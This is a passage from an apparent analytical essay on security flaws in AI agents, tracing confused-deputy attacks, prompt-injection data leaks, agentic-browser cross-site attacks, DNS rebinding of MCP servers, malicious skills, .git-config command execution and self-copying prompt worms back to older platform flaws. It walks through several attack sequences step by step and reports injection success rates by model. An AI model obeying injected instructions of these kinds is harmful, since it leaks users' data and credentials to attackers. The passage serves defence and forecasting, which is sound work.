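Wei and Pu explain that testers miss races more easily than buffer overflows because an overflow is a mistake at one point in a program, while a race needs two operations in the right order, a file or folder that the attacker can change, and an attack between the two operations. They monitored about 130 common Linux utilities and found potential races in five, including the widely used text editors *vi* and *emacs*.

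Races in agents can also be mistaken for other problems. If a race causes an agent to buy a $700 ticket despite the user's $600 limit, the user may blame the model for ignoring the limit, and nobody files a CVE. An analyst might reasonably label the Cursor flaw as command execution or missing authorization, and a search for CWE-367, the label for check-to-use races, would then miss it.

Researchers have also paid little attention to these races. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on them, "Mind the Gap" and the browser study. It leaves out Xu's desktop study from April, so its count is slightly low.

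A low count of CWE-367 records would therefore be weak evidence that agents rarely have races. Flaws like Cursor's may be easier to document, because a tester can approve an entry, change it and reproduce the result every time, without having to hit a gap of a few milliseconds. A forecaster should estimate stale approvals separately from races that occur while a model is planning, and expect the records to capture a larger share of the stale approvals.

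## Tracing the confused deputy

A confused deputy attack requires only a program whose authority an outsider can misdirect. Unlike a race condition attack, it doesn't depend on timing or on something changing after a check.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy says he changed some inessential details.

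1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. The company's programmers made the compiler record statistics in another SYSX file. To allow this, they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
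4. The operating system saw that the compiler had the licence and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The obvious fixes would not have worked. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A ban on the billing file's name would have needed updating for each new sensitive file. Even if the compiler's own licence had covered only the statistics file, a user could still have named that file as the output destination. Cutting a deputy's permissions reduces the damage but doesn't stop others from misusing the ones that remain.

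Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own licence, with no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Forecasters can look for the same condition in agent systems, where a program acts with its own authority on a target chosen by someone with less. The compiler's debugging code was correct when it was written and became flawed only when someone added the licence. Connecting a new tool to an agent can likewise create a flaw in code that was previously correct.

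Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. That would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify an object and grant the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

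### The deputy on later platforms

| Case | Deputy | Its authority | Who misdirects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged Unix program | The program | Its owner's rights | The user running it | Switch to the user's identity before acting for the user |
| Cross-site request forgery | The victim's browser | Login cookies | Another website | A secret value in the site's own forms |
| Clickjacking | The victim's browser | Login cookies and a genuine click | A page that disguises the real button | A secret in the address of the button's page |
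| Server-side request forgery | Software that fetches web addresses | Its place inside a private network | Whoever supplies the address | Usually only limits on where it can connect |
| Cross-account cloud access | A service company | Access to its customers' accounts | Another customer | An identifier for the customer who made the request |

On Unix, a setuid program runs with the rights of the account that owns it, no matter who starts it. Truscott and Ellis (1981), in *On the Correctness of Set-User-ID programs*, warned that some versions of popular games opened files or ran commands for the player without first giving up those rights. Bishop (1987), in *How To Write a Setuid Program*, describes a site where the administrator account owned the games. Players could open a command shell from them, and the shell had the administrator's rights until someone noticed and the site fixed the problem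 that day.

A mailing-list post, *Guide to writing secure setuid programs?*, describes a neater remedy for a program that collects students' homework. The program uses the instructor's rights to create one file in the instructor's directory, then switches back to the student's identity to read the assignment and copy it into the file. The open file works much like a capability, because the program can still use it after giving up the instructor's other rights.

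Cross-site request forgery exploits browsers' traditional practice of attaching a site's cookies to every request to that site, whichever page caused the request. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* calls this ambient authority because the browser supplies it automatically. If the site puts a secret value in its form and requires that value in the request, an outside page can't forge the request because it can't read the value.

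In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell added a variant called login CSRF, in which the attacker's page logs the victim into an honest site under the attacker's account. They also considered having the browser report which site caused each request. The existing Referer header did roughly this, but Stanford Web Security Research summarises a test on 283,945 advertisement views in which networks often blocked the header for privacy reasons. The paper proposed a new header, Origin, to avoid that problem.

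Both remedies restore lost information about who is making a request. *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that lists of permitted users can't produce correct access decisions when more than two parties are involved, because this information disappears as messages pass between them.

In clickjacking, the attacker loads a genuine page in a transparent frame over something harmless, such as a game. A user who tries to click on the game presses a button on the genuine page instead. A secret value in the form doesn't help, because the genuine page supplies it. Sites can refuse to appear in frames, but Waterken points out that an attacker could instead switch the whole browser to the genuine page just before an expected click. A secret in the page's address would stop both versions, but users couldn't safely share that address.

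The web-to-text server that fetched internal pages for anyone was a confused deputy, open to server-side request forgery. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another case, in which a malicious MCP server supplies addresses during login and the user's MCP client fetches them. If the client runs in a cloud data centre, one of those addresses may lead to an internal service that issues credentials. The recommended defences include blocking private addresses, checking every redirect and sending traffic through a filtering proxy. These narrow the deputy's authority but don't establish who chose the address, which may be why the flaw is so persistent.

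**Cloud services.** AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a company that monitors customers' cloud accounts. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that the company can take on, and tells the company the role's name. The name isn't secret, so another customer can submit it as their own and have the company work on the first customer's account. To prevent this, the company assigns each customer an external ID and includes it whenever it uses a role for that customer. If the first customer's role accepts only ID 12345, a request made for the second customer fails because it carries 67890.

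NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes the external ID as a way for the company to prove which customer it is acting for. This works only if the company chooses the ID, because otherwise the second customer could ask for the first customer's ID, 12345.

### A deputy in the MCP specification

The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), has its own paragraph on confused deputies. The case concerns a proxy, an MCP server that connects many client programs to another company's service, such as an online calendar. The calendar company knows the proxy by one fixed ID, whichever client is using it. The protocol's security guide sets out the attack:

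1. A user connects an honest client and approves access on the calendar company's consent page. The company leaves a cookie in the user's browser recording that the user approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving an address the attacker controls as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts the approval process for the new client.
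4. The user clicks. The calendar company finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the calendar as the victim.

The user had agreed to one client, and the proxy's fixed ID made that agreement cover every client. The remedy is similar to the external ID. The proxy must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and ask the user before it contacts the calendar company.

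The attack does not involve a language model, so it is a conventional recurrence that someone familiar with the cloud case could have predicted. The July version of the protocol deprecates the registration method the attack uses, but proxies that still support that method remain exposed.

### What agent frameworks check

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) looks for the model-mediated version of the confused deputy in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. For each one, the paper examines whether ordinary code, by default, checks the values in a model's tool call against a policy before running the call, and refuses to run it if the check fails.

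None of the three did. All of them let a developer choose which tools the agent has. The paper calls this a capability gate, which is different from a capability in Hardy's sense. They can also check a value's format, but a correctly formatted account number can belong to a thief. Stripe's toolkit adds a restricted key that limits the kinds of operation available, but within those limits the toolkit forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies.

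To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system. The test doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a model to produce that call. For that, he cites his separate test of 27 models with injected instructions that looked like part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action 60.3% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, which attempted it every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did.

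ScopeGate, a proposed remedy for the confused deputy problem, is a program that sits between the model and the tools. It blocks any tool that isn't in the operator's policy, any restricted value that isn't on an approved list, and any payment above a ceiling. Some actions also need a key that guards against accidental repetition. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 forbidden calls from a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch.

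ScopeGate was tested on only ten legitimate calls, all of which it allowed. It also has the weakness of Hardy's narrower licence. If the approved list contains every customer of a shop, an injected instruction can still send a refund to the wrong customer, as long as the amount is under the ceiling. This is possible because the policy defines which payments are acceptable in general but doesn't establish who requested a particular one.

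Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim a CVE for any of the three products, because their developers leave these checks to whoever builds the agent. A forecaster who counts CVE records will therefore miss this gap unless someone reports it in a finished product.

### Leaks the user never sees

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested a different misuse, in which a web page induces an agent to send out private data. Their agent automatically fetched any address the user mentioned and added the page's text to its context window, which also held a secret such as an access key. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained a hidden instruction to send out the secret, either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. They tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total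 of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a safety test that checked only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the server.

These rates are weak evidence of how leading products would perform, because the researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small, old model, and deliberately made the attack easy. They put the secret in plain view and gave the model minimal instructions. At least part of the comparison of defences is more useful.

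| Defence, 30 runs each | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Marking the page's text as untrusted | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in pages | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Allowing connections only to listed sites | 0% |

With the list of permitted sites, the model still tried to send the secret every time, but ordinary code blocked it. Two filters that inspected outgoing text also reduced leaks to zero, but recorded attempts fell too, to 23.3% with one filter and zero with the other. A filter that acts after the model makes its request shouldn't change how often the model tries, so I wouldn't rely on those two results.

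The figures on splitting the secret are also inconsistent. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of split runs, but within the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first. Their counts of contact with the server are consistent, and show contact in 99% of runs with a whole secret and 77% with a split one.

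A list of permitted sites is also weaker in practice than in this test, because an attacker may be able to receive data through a permitted site.

### Agentic browsers and the return of old web flaws

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks that did this. An agentic browser has a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. In one attack, the agent put private data into the name of a non-existent subdomain of a permitted site. Anyone who could observe the browser's DNS lookup for that name could read the data. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

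The browsers' agents used the user's cookies automatically, so several old attacks had close equivalents:

- A page told the agent to open a login link, which silently put the user into the attacker's account. This is login CSRF with the agent as deputy.
- A page told the agent to read a site where the user was logged in and pass on what it found. Trail of Bits calls this functionally identical to CSRF, but it is worse in one respect, because a classic forged request doesn't normally let the attacker read the reply.
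- A direct message on Instagram contained instructions that the agent followed when the user asked for a summary. This resembles cross-site scripting stored on a site for later visitors.

The secret value that stops ordinary CSRF offers little protection here, because an agent can open the genuine form, which contains the secret, and submit it as the user would. The browser's same-origin policy normally stops one site's code from reading another site's pages, but the agent can read pages from both sites.

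Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026. They succeeded in stealing data across sites on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer, mainly because their agents could do less. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt-injection attack. Such refusals are another way that flaws of this kind can go unrecorded.

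Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every site whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, only to the listed site if there were one, and nowhere if there were two or more.

This would stop a malicious page from sending the agent to the user's bank. It wouldn't fully stop the Instagram attack, because the attacker's message and the user's private messages come from the same site, and the agent could leak the data by replying on Instagram. It would also rule out much ordinary work, such as comparing two shops and buying from the cheaper one. The firm's short-term suggestion, running the agent without the user's cookies, is simpler, but the agent then can't use any account unless the user logs in again.

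### Whose authority, and what the user meant

In Hardy's case, the operating system could have decided whether to allow the request if it had known which authority the compiler meant to use. The user had no right to the billing file, so a request on the user's authority would have failed. An agent answering a supplier's email usually has only the user's authority, and the user is entitled to attach any document. No list of permissions records whether the user wanted this document attached. Lan and colleagues also make this distinction, describing the agent as uncertain about what its principal intended, not about which principal it serves.

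I think they concede too much. Part of the problem is still the original confused deputy problem, because the supplier is a second party with less authority, just like the Tymshare user. If the framework could establish that the attachment came from the supplier's text, it could refuse without knowing anything else about the user's wishes.

The Unix remedy still transfers badly to agents. A setuid program can switch to the player's identity because the player has an account with its own permissions, but a supplier has no account on the user's computer, so an agent acting with the supplier's authority could do nothing. Yet the user wants the email to have some influence, since it contains the order number. Li and colleagues also found no lower privilege level inside current agents for a framework to switch to.

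An agent that misreads a request and writes to the wrong supplier has misused its authority, but it is not a confused deputy because nobody deliberately misdirected it. Forecasters should leave such mistakes out of the count, or the class will come to include every error an agent makes.

### Capabilities and tasks nobody can scope

For the supplier's email, a capability design would give the agent only the rights to read this message, read this order, and reply to this sender. An injected instruction to attach the payroll file would fail, even if nobody recognised it as malicious, because the agent would have no reference to that file.

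*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves, for a small programming language, that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. The paper counts a program as free of confused deputies if, for every sensitive location, either the final value is the same whatever the attacker does or the attacker could have written that value there directly. Capabilities stop an attacker from handing the deputy a forbidden target, but not from influencing what the deputy writes to a target it already has, or which of two permitted actions it takes.

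Much of an agent's work is of that second kind. The supplier's email can't add the payroll file, but it can affect what the reply promises. Rajani and colleagues instead propose tracking which parties influenced each value and blocking writes that a less trusted party has affected. In the programming language they study, full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack. Applied strictly to the email task, it would also block the reply, because the reply depends on an order number the supplier provided. Their definition therefore lets a programmer mark some influence as intended. For an agent, someone would have to decide which influence is intended for each kind of task.

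Despite CaMeL's name, its tags are closer to this tracking than to Hardy's capabilities. Simpler tracking misses some influences, and the gap in how CaMeL handles branches is one example.

Capabilities for agents also have to stay out of the context window. The secret addresses that Waterken recommends are capabilities in text form, so a page that can make an agent leak an access key can make it leak a secret address too. The same risk applies to the identifiers that MCP servers issue for things like shopping carts, which travel through ordinary tool calls. The MCP guide forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of who is calling, and recommends tying each identifier to a user. This is less simple than a pure capability, but it seems the right choice when a model handles the text.

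The harder objection is that somebody has to decide which capabilities to grant. An agent asked to "send the delivery date" needs one order file, but an agent asked to "sort out the late delivery" might need the contract, a year of emails, a colleague's calendar and the carrier's website, and nobody knows which until it has started reading. Roesner and Kohlbrenner make the same point about browsers, where a request may require information from several sites or open tabs. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, also notes that web agents often have to work across the boundaries browsers use to separate sites.

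Granting an agent every permission in advance gives it the same kind of broad licence the compiler had. Asking the user for permission each time removes much of the benefit of having an agent, and Lan and colleagues doubt that users can tell whether a request described as a connection check is genuine. Letting the model choose its own permissions after it has read outside text allows whoever supplied the text to influence them, which is why Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model.

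Users can sometimes grant access through their ordinary actions. When someone picks a file in an "open" window, the choice can both identify the file and permit the program to read it. An agent could likewise get access to the email the user has open and the order they have selected, and ask only when it needs more. This works well for tasks that start from items the user can point to, but it suits search tasks poorly because finding those items is the purpose of the task.

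The objection is therefore strongest against general assistants and browsers. A refund agent, by contrast, does the same few tasks, and its operator can list the accounts and amounts in advance. If developers adopt these controls, confused-deputy flaws should decline first in such narrow agents. A single forecast for all AI agents would average them with general assistants, for which nobody has yet shown how to grant the right permissions before the work begins.

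## Tracing exposed services, trusted add-ons and worms

An attacker has to trick a confused deputy, but some products are open to attack without a trick, because their developers left a service open to everyone, gave every add-on the user's full rights, or let a file start a program as soon as someone opened it. These choices make a product easier to set up, but they also give a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, much of what it needs to spread.

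### Services open to anyone

By default, older versions of MongoDB, a popular database, accepted connections from any network and required no password. These settings were convenient for trying it out on a laptop, but many people kept them on servers connected to the internet. In January 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of these databases and left ransom notes. Later that year, MongoDB changed the default so that a new database accepted connections only from its own machine.

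The Mirai worm of 2016 relied on a similar mistake. It tried about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords on cameras and routers, and infected hundreds of thousands of them.

A service belongs to this class if an untrusted party can connect to it and can supply any proof of identity it requires. A service with a default password that anyone can look up meets the second condition, as does one with no password.

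OpenClaw's gateway passes messages between chat platforms, the model and the tools. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a March 2026 investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of OpenClaw's administrative interfaces open to the internet. These interfaces exposed complete configuration files, including keys to the owners' other accounts. The gateway also accounts for 121 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, more than any other component. But those advisories cover many kinds of mistake, so the figure can't be used as a base rate for open services.

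### How a web page reaches a local MCP server

Many MCP servers accept connections only from the computer they run on, and some developers have treated this as a reason not to require a password. But the user's browser runs on that computer too, and it runs scripts written by strangers. The browser's same-origin policy should stop those scripts from reading the local server's replies. DNS is the system that turns site names into numerical addresses, and DNS rebinding gets around the policy by changing the address a site's name refers to.

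1. A developer starts an MCP server on port 3000 of a laptop. It has no password.
2. The developer visits an attacker's site. The browser looks up the site's name, and the attacker's DNS server returns the site's real address, marked as valid for only a few seconds. The attacker also uses port 3000, because browsers treat a different port as a different origin.
3. The browser loads the page and runs its script.
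4. The script requests more data from the same name. The first answer has expired, so the browser looks the name up again. This time the attacker's DNS server returns 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.
5. The browser sends the request to the MCP server. The name and port haven't changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply, and the script can start calling the server's tools.

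The server can detect this because each request includes the site name the browser used to reach it. A local server should accept only names such as "localhost" and reject the attacker's. Requiring a password would also work, since the script wouldn't have it.

CVE-2025-66414 arose because MCP's TypeScript SDK, a toolkit for building servers and clients, did not make this check by default. He et al. found two DNS-rebinding flaws among 24 MCP vulnerabilities and traced both to the original specification, which defined how messages should work but left several connection protections unspecified. An omission like this can spread to every server built with the toolkit. Researchers described an early form of DNS rebinding against Java applets in 1996, so a forecaster could have listed it before anyone wrote an MCP server.

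### The link that leaked OpenClaw's token

CVE-2026-25253 affected versions of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29. If a user clicked a link containing an attacker's gateway address, OpenClaw would connect to that address without asking for confirmation and send its authentication token. Zheng and colleagues explain that the attacker could then use the token to take full control of the victim's OpenClaw and run code on the victim's machine.

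The problem was the automatic connection, which saved users a step. The gateway did require a token, so authentication was not missing in the strict sense, and a forecaster who searched only for CWE-306 (missing authentication) could easily overlook the problem.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe the same mistake in two other parts of OpenClaw. One was a tool that accepted a gateway address in its calls, so an injected prompt could in principle have caused the same leak. The link was a conventional recurrence and the tool call could be a model-mediated one, but developers can fix both in ordinary code by restricting where the software can connect.

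### Add-ons with the user's full rights

Microsoft's ActiveX, introduced in 1996, let web pages install small programs that ran with all the user's rights. Internet Explorer checked each program's digital signature and asked the user to approve it. A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't limit what the program can do. The programmer Fred McLain demonstrated this with a signed ActiveX program that shut down the visitor's computer. Office macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, had similarly broad access.

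Browser extensions and software packages added another problem, because someone new can gain control of an add-on that users already trust. In 2014, Google removed two Chrome extensions after their new owners used automatic updates to insert advertising. Packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, can include a script that runs during installation. Zheng and colleagues report that in early 2026 an attacker stole publishing credentials from the maintainer of Axios, a widely used package. The attacker then released a version whose installation script fetched a remote-control program for Windows, Linux or macOS. The attack reached systems running OpenClaw.

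This class also has two conditions. The product gives an add-on more authority than its job requires, and an untrusted party can publish or change the add-on without effective review. Restricting the add-on's authority to what its job requires limits the damage even when reviewers miss something.

Agent skills meet both conditions. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw, which treats skills as trusted instructions, installed them without checking a signature. They analyse "yahoofinance", a malicious skill on OpenClaw's public marketplace, ClawHub. It was advertised as a source of financial data but didn't provide any. Its instructions led the agent to tell users that they must first install a helper program, which was the attacker's software. The skill itself contained only text and links, so the marketplace's scanner had little to detect.

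The paper's abstract describes the attack as taking place entirely within the model's context, but in its detailed account the user starts the program. The difference matters for defence because a sandbox around the agent doesn't restrict commands the user runs outside it. In this case, the agent mainly made a familiar social engineering trick more persuasive.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%. The total reached 1,184 as the investigation into the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, widened. Such counts depend heavily on the scanner. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions in which only one of three scanners flagged more than 80% of the suspect skills, and all three agreed on 0.69%. One scanner mainly looked for bundled malware, while another assessed the skills' instructions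 to the agent.

CVE records miss most malicious add-ons. Only 28 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concern plugins and skills, although investigators identified more than a thousand malicious skills. A malicious skill normally gets no CVE number because it is an attack rather than a flaw in a product. A forecast about add-ons should therefore count marketplace removals separately from vulnerabilities in the software that loads them.

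### Files that run commands when opened

AutoRun, a feature of Windows 95, let a CD name a program that Windows would start when the user inserted the disc. It made installing software easier, but worms such as Conficker later used it to spread on USB sticks. Word documents could also contain macros that ran when a user opened the document. The Concept virus of 1995 copied itself into Word's default template, and from there into other documents.

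This class requires a program that runs commands named in a file from an untrusted party before the user has agreed to trust the file.

Coding agents met both conditions in 2026 because of how they use Git. Each Git project has a hidden settings folder, and one setting can name a helper program that finds changed files faster. Git runs this helper whenever it checks the project's status. Many coding agents check the status in the background to see which files have changed, so a malicious project can run its own command by naming it as the helper.

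The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold Security found eight such flaws in seven agents. Four remained unpatched when the article appeared on 2 September. The commands ran with the user's rights, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, they ran before the user had agreed to trust the project, and in Qwen Code, before the user had logged in.

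An ordinary Git download doesn't copy these settings, so the victim has to receive the project as files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive.

Manifold summarised the flaw as "not in the model, or in anything new". Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' editors had already fixed similar ways around their trust prompts, with CVE numbers from 2021 and 2022. Anthropic had also fixed part of the problem in November 2025, when it stopped Claude Code from running the status check before the user accepted the trust prompt. Manifold found the same behaviour in a version released in June 2026. Anthropic soon fixed it again, but a second way around the prompt in Claude Code was among the four unpatched flaws.

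This is a clear conventional recurrence, and a forecaster who treated coding agents as a kind of code editor would have predicted it. On the day Manifold retested the other agents, OpenAI published three CVEs for the same class in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups. Since several groups found flaws of this class independently, such flaws are probably not hard to find.

### From the Morris worm to copied prompts

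The Morris worm of November 1988 broke into machines by exploiting the overflow in *fingerd*, using a debugging option that administrators had left on in the mail program *sendmail*, and guessing weak passwords. Many machines also accepted users from other listed machines without a password, so one compromised account could give access to several more. Urgent Communications' *Zero-click GenAI worm spreads malware, poisoning models* repeats the usual rough estimate that the worm disabled a tenth of the internet.

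For *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a prompt-based worm called Morris II. Its main target was an email assistant that stores past messages and retrieves the most relevant ones when writing a reply.

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model. The assistant stores it.
2. Another person writes to the same user. The assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background.
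3. The model follows the instructions. It copies them into its reply, along with private details from other emails.
4. The other person's assistant stores the reply, and the process can start again from there.

The researchers tested this on virtual machines with 50 real emails from one author's account, deliberately using assistants they had written themselves instead of existing products. With Gemini Pro and GPT-4, the worm reached a new host about once in every 2 to 20 emails. When the assistant retrieved only a few emails for each reply, the model copied the instructions perfectly, but the malicious email was seldom among those retrieved. Retrieving more emails made the malicious one more likely to be included but made the copying less reliable.

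These results measure single hops, not an outbreak. A rough condition for an outbreak is

*n* × *s* × *p* > 1

where *n* is the number of people an infected assistant replies to, *s* is the share of them who use a vulnerable assistant, and *p* is the chance that a reply carries a working copy. With 50 correspondents and *p* at 0.1, the worm infects two new assistants on average if 40% of correspondents use a vulnerable one. At 10%, it infects only half an assistant on average and dies out. The early experiments say something about *p* but nothing about *s*, which depends on how many people adopt similar products.

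A January 2025 revision of the paper tested chains of infection and added a detector that caught every worm in its tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. The detector also worked on worms with unfamiliar wording. PIGuard's failures against adaptive attacks are still a reason for caution about any detector that an attacker can study.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on unmodified OpenClaw, run on an isolated network. A message caused the agent to save the worm's instructions in a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The agent then sent the instructions to other agents in shared chat channels. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, and the rate was 82% when the worm spread through a malicious skill. Chains reached up to five hops and weakened mainly because models reworded the instructions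 as they passed them on, which did not happen with the 1988 worm.

| | Morris worm | Morris II | AgentWorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Software flaws, weak passwords, trust between machines | An email that the assistant stores | A message, web page or skill |
| Copying | The worm transfers and starts its own program | The model repeats the instructions in a reply | The agent saves the instructions and sends them on |
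| Way out | Network connections | Automatic replies | Shared chat channels |
| Setting | The public internet | The researchers' own assistants | Unmodified OpenClaw on a test network |

All three worms need software that acts on incoming data, a way to make a working copy, and contact with more targets of the same kind. An agent that reads outside messages and sends its own meets all of these conditions in normal use. If the agent lacks permission to send messages, a prompt worm can still do damage on one machine, but spreading to others is much harder.

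### What has appeared outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there were no known public reports of a prompt spreading from agent to agent outside a test. It may still have happened, since a worm with no obvious effects could be as hard for users to notice as the leaks in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

The closest case is SANDWORM_MODE, which *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm* dates to 20 February 2026. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes it as a worm in npm packages that steals developers' keys and uses a fake MCP server to spread through AI coding assistants. It combines a malicious add-on with an attack that works through the model, but it is still a program that arrives in a package.

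In another incident, an attacker compromised the package for Cline, a coding agent, and used it to install OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 machines. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) calls this the first real hint of an agent worm, though not quite a worm itself.

Ordinary package worms, which don't require a language model, are much better established. Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) describes how a poisoned package steals a developer's publishing credentials, then uses them to add the worm to every other package that developer can publish. Antipov's *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* (2026) put one August wave of the Shai-Hulud worm at 444 packages, though the count is unsettled. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports another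 case in October.

Demonstrations have moved from home-made assistants to commercial products. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports on Håkon Måløy's attack on Microsoft Copilot for Word. Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text. When someone used that document as a source, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. The Concept macro virus spread between Word documents in much the same way, but this attack doesn't need a macro. OpenAI also found self-copying prompts in simulations, where agents put them into their own emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools.

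The phrase "AI worm" can also mean a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new computer. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4. The researchers had given the machines common vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't indicate how far the worm would spread in a real company. It attacks computers whether or not they run an agent. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, covers an Anthropic warning about worms in home networks, which likewise concerns attacks on household devices.

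A forecast of "the first AI worm" could therefore come true in several unrelated ways. A usable definition of a prompt worm would require a model to reproduce the attacker's instructions, another person's agent to act on the copy without further help from the attacker, and both to happen outside a test.

### Why convenient defaults bring these flaws back

Few of these cases depend on anything new about language models. The Git setting, the local server without a password and the add-on with full rights would be dangerous in any developer tool. They returned because each makes setup easier and developers are competing for new users. The resulting harm comes later and often affects someone else.

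Most people also keep the default settings. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely in the tests, but Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations and found none that enabled the controls that could break the infection cycle. A safety feature that users must turn on may therefore make little difference to a forecast.

A bad default affects more users when software is adopted quickly. OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub within four days of taking its current name in January 2026. Li, Shu and colleagues note that it had no security response team at the time and did not require code review for skills. They argue that the features that made it accessible, including broad access to the computer and an open marketplace, created its most serious vulnerabilities. Popularity also raises *s*, the share of contacts a worm can infect.

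The evidence that fast growth causes these flaws is weaker than the evidence that defaults do. OpenClaw's 470 advisories in eleven weeks partly reflect a coordinated audit and the attention researchers give to popular products. A slow-growing agent with the same defaults might have just as many flaws but far fewer reports. New technology also matters more for some of these classes than for others. Prompt worms exist only because models follow and repeat text, and malicious skills are harder to scan for because their instructions can be ordinary English.

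Anyone can check an agent's defaults before the first vulnerability report, which helps forecasters. Installing a new agent on a spare machine will show whether it listens for outside connections, asks for a password, sandboxes its tools, and runs anything from a project before the user agrees to trust it. The check is worth repeating after major updates, since the Claude Code case shows that an insecure default can return after being fixed. Changing a default can protect new users immediately, as it did with MongoDB, but older installations stay exposed until their owners update them or change the settings.

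## Comparing past patterns with the agent flaws of 2025 and 2026

A forecaster who knew the history of earlier platforms could have made a fairly specific list of flaws to expect in agents: injection in the ordinary code around the model, injection into the model itself, path errors, command filters that interpret commands differently from the shell, check-to-use races, confused deputies, services open to anyone, add-ons with too much access, and, in native components only, memory corruption. By late 2026, researchers had published enough collections of agent flaws to compare with this list. None of the collections is a random sample of existing flaws, and they differ on which classes are most common.

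### The collections

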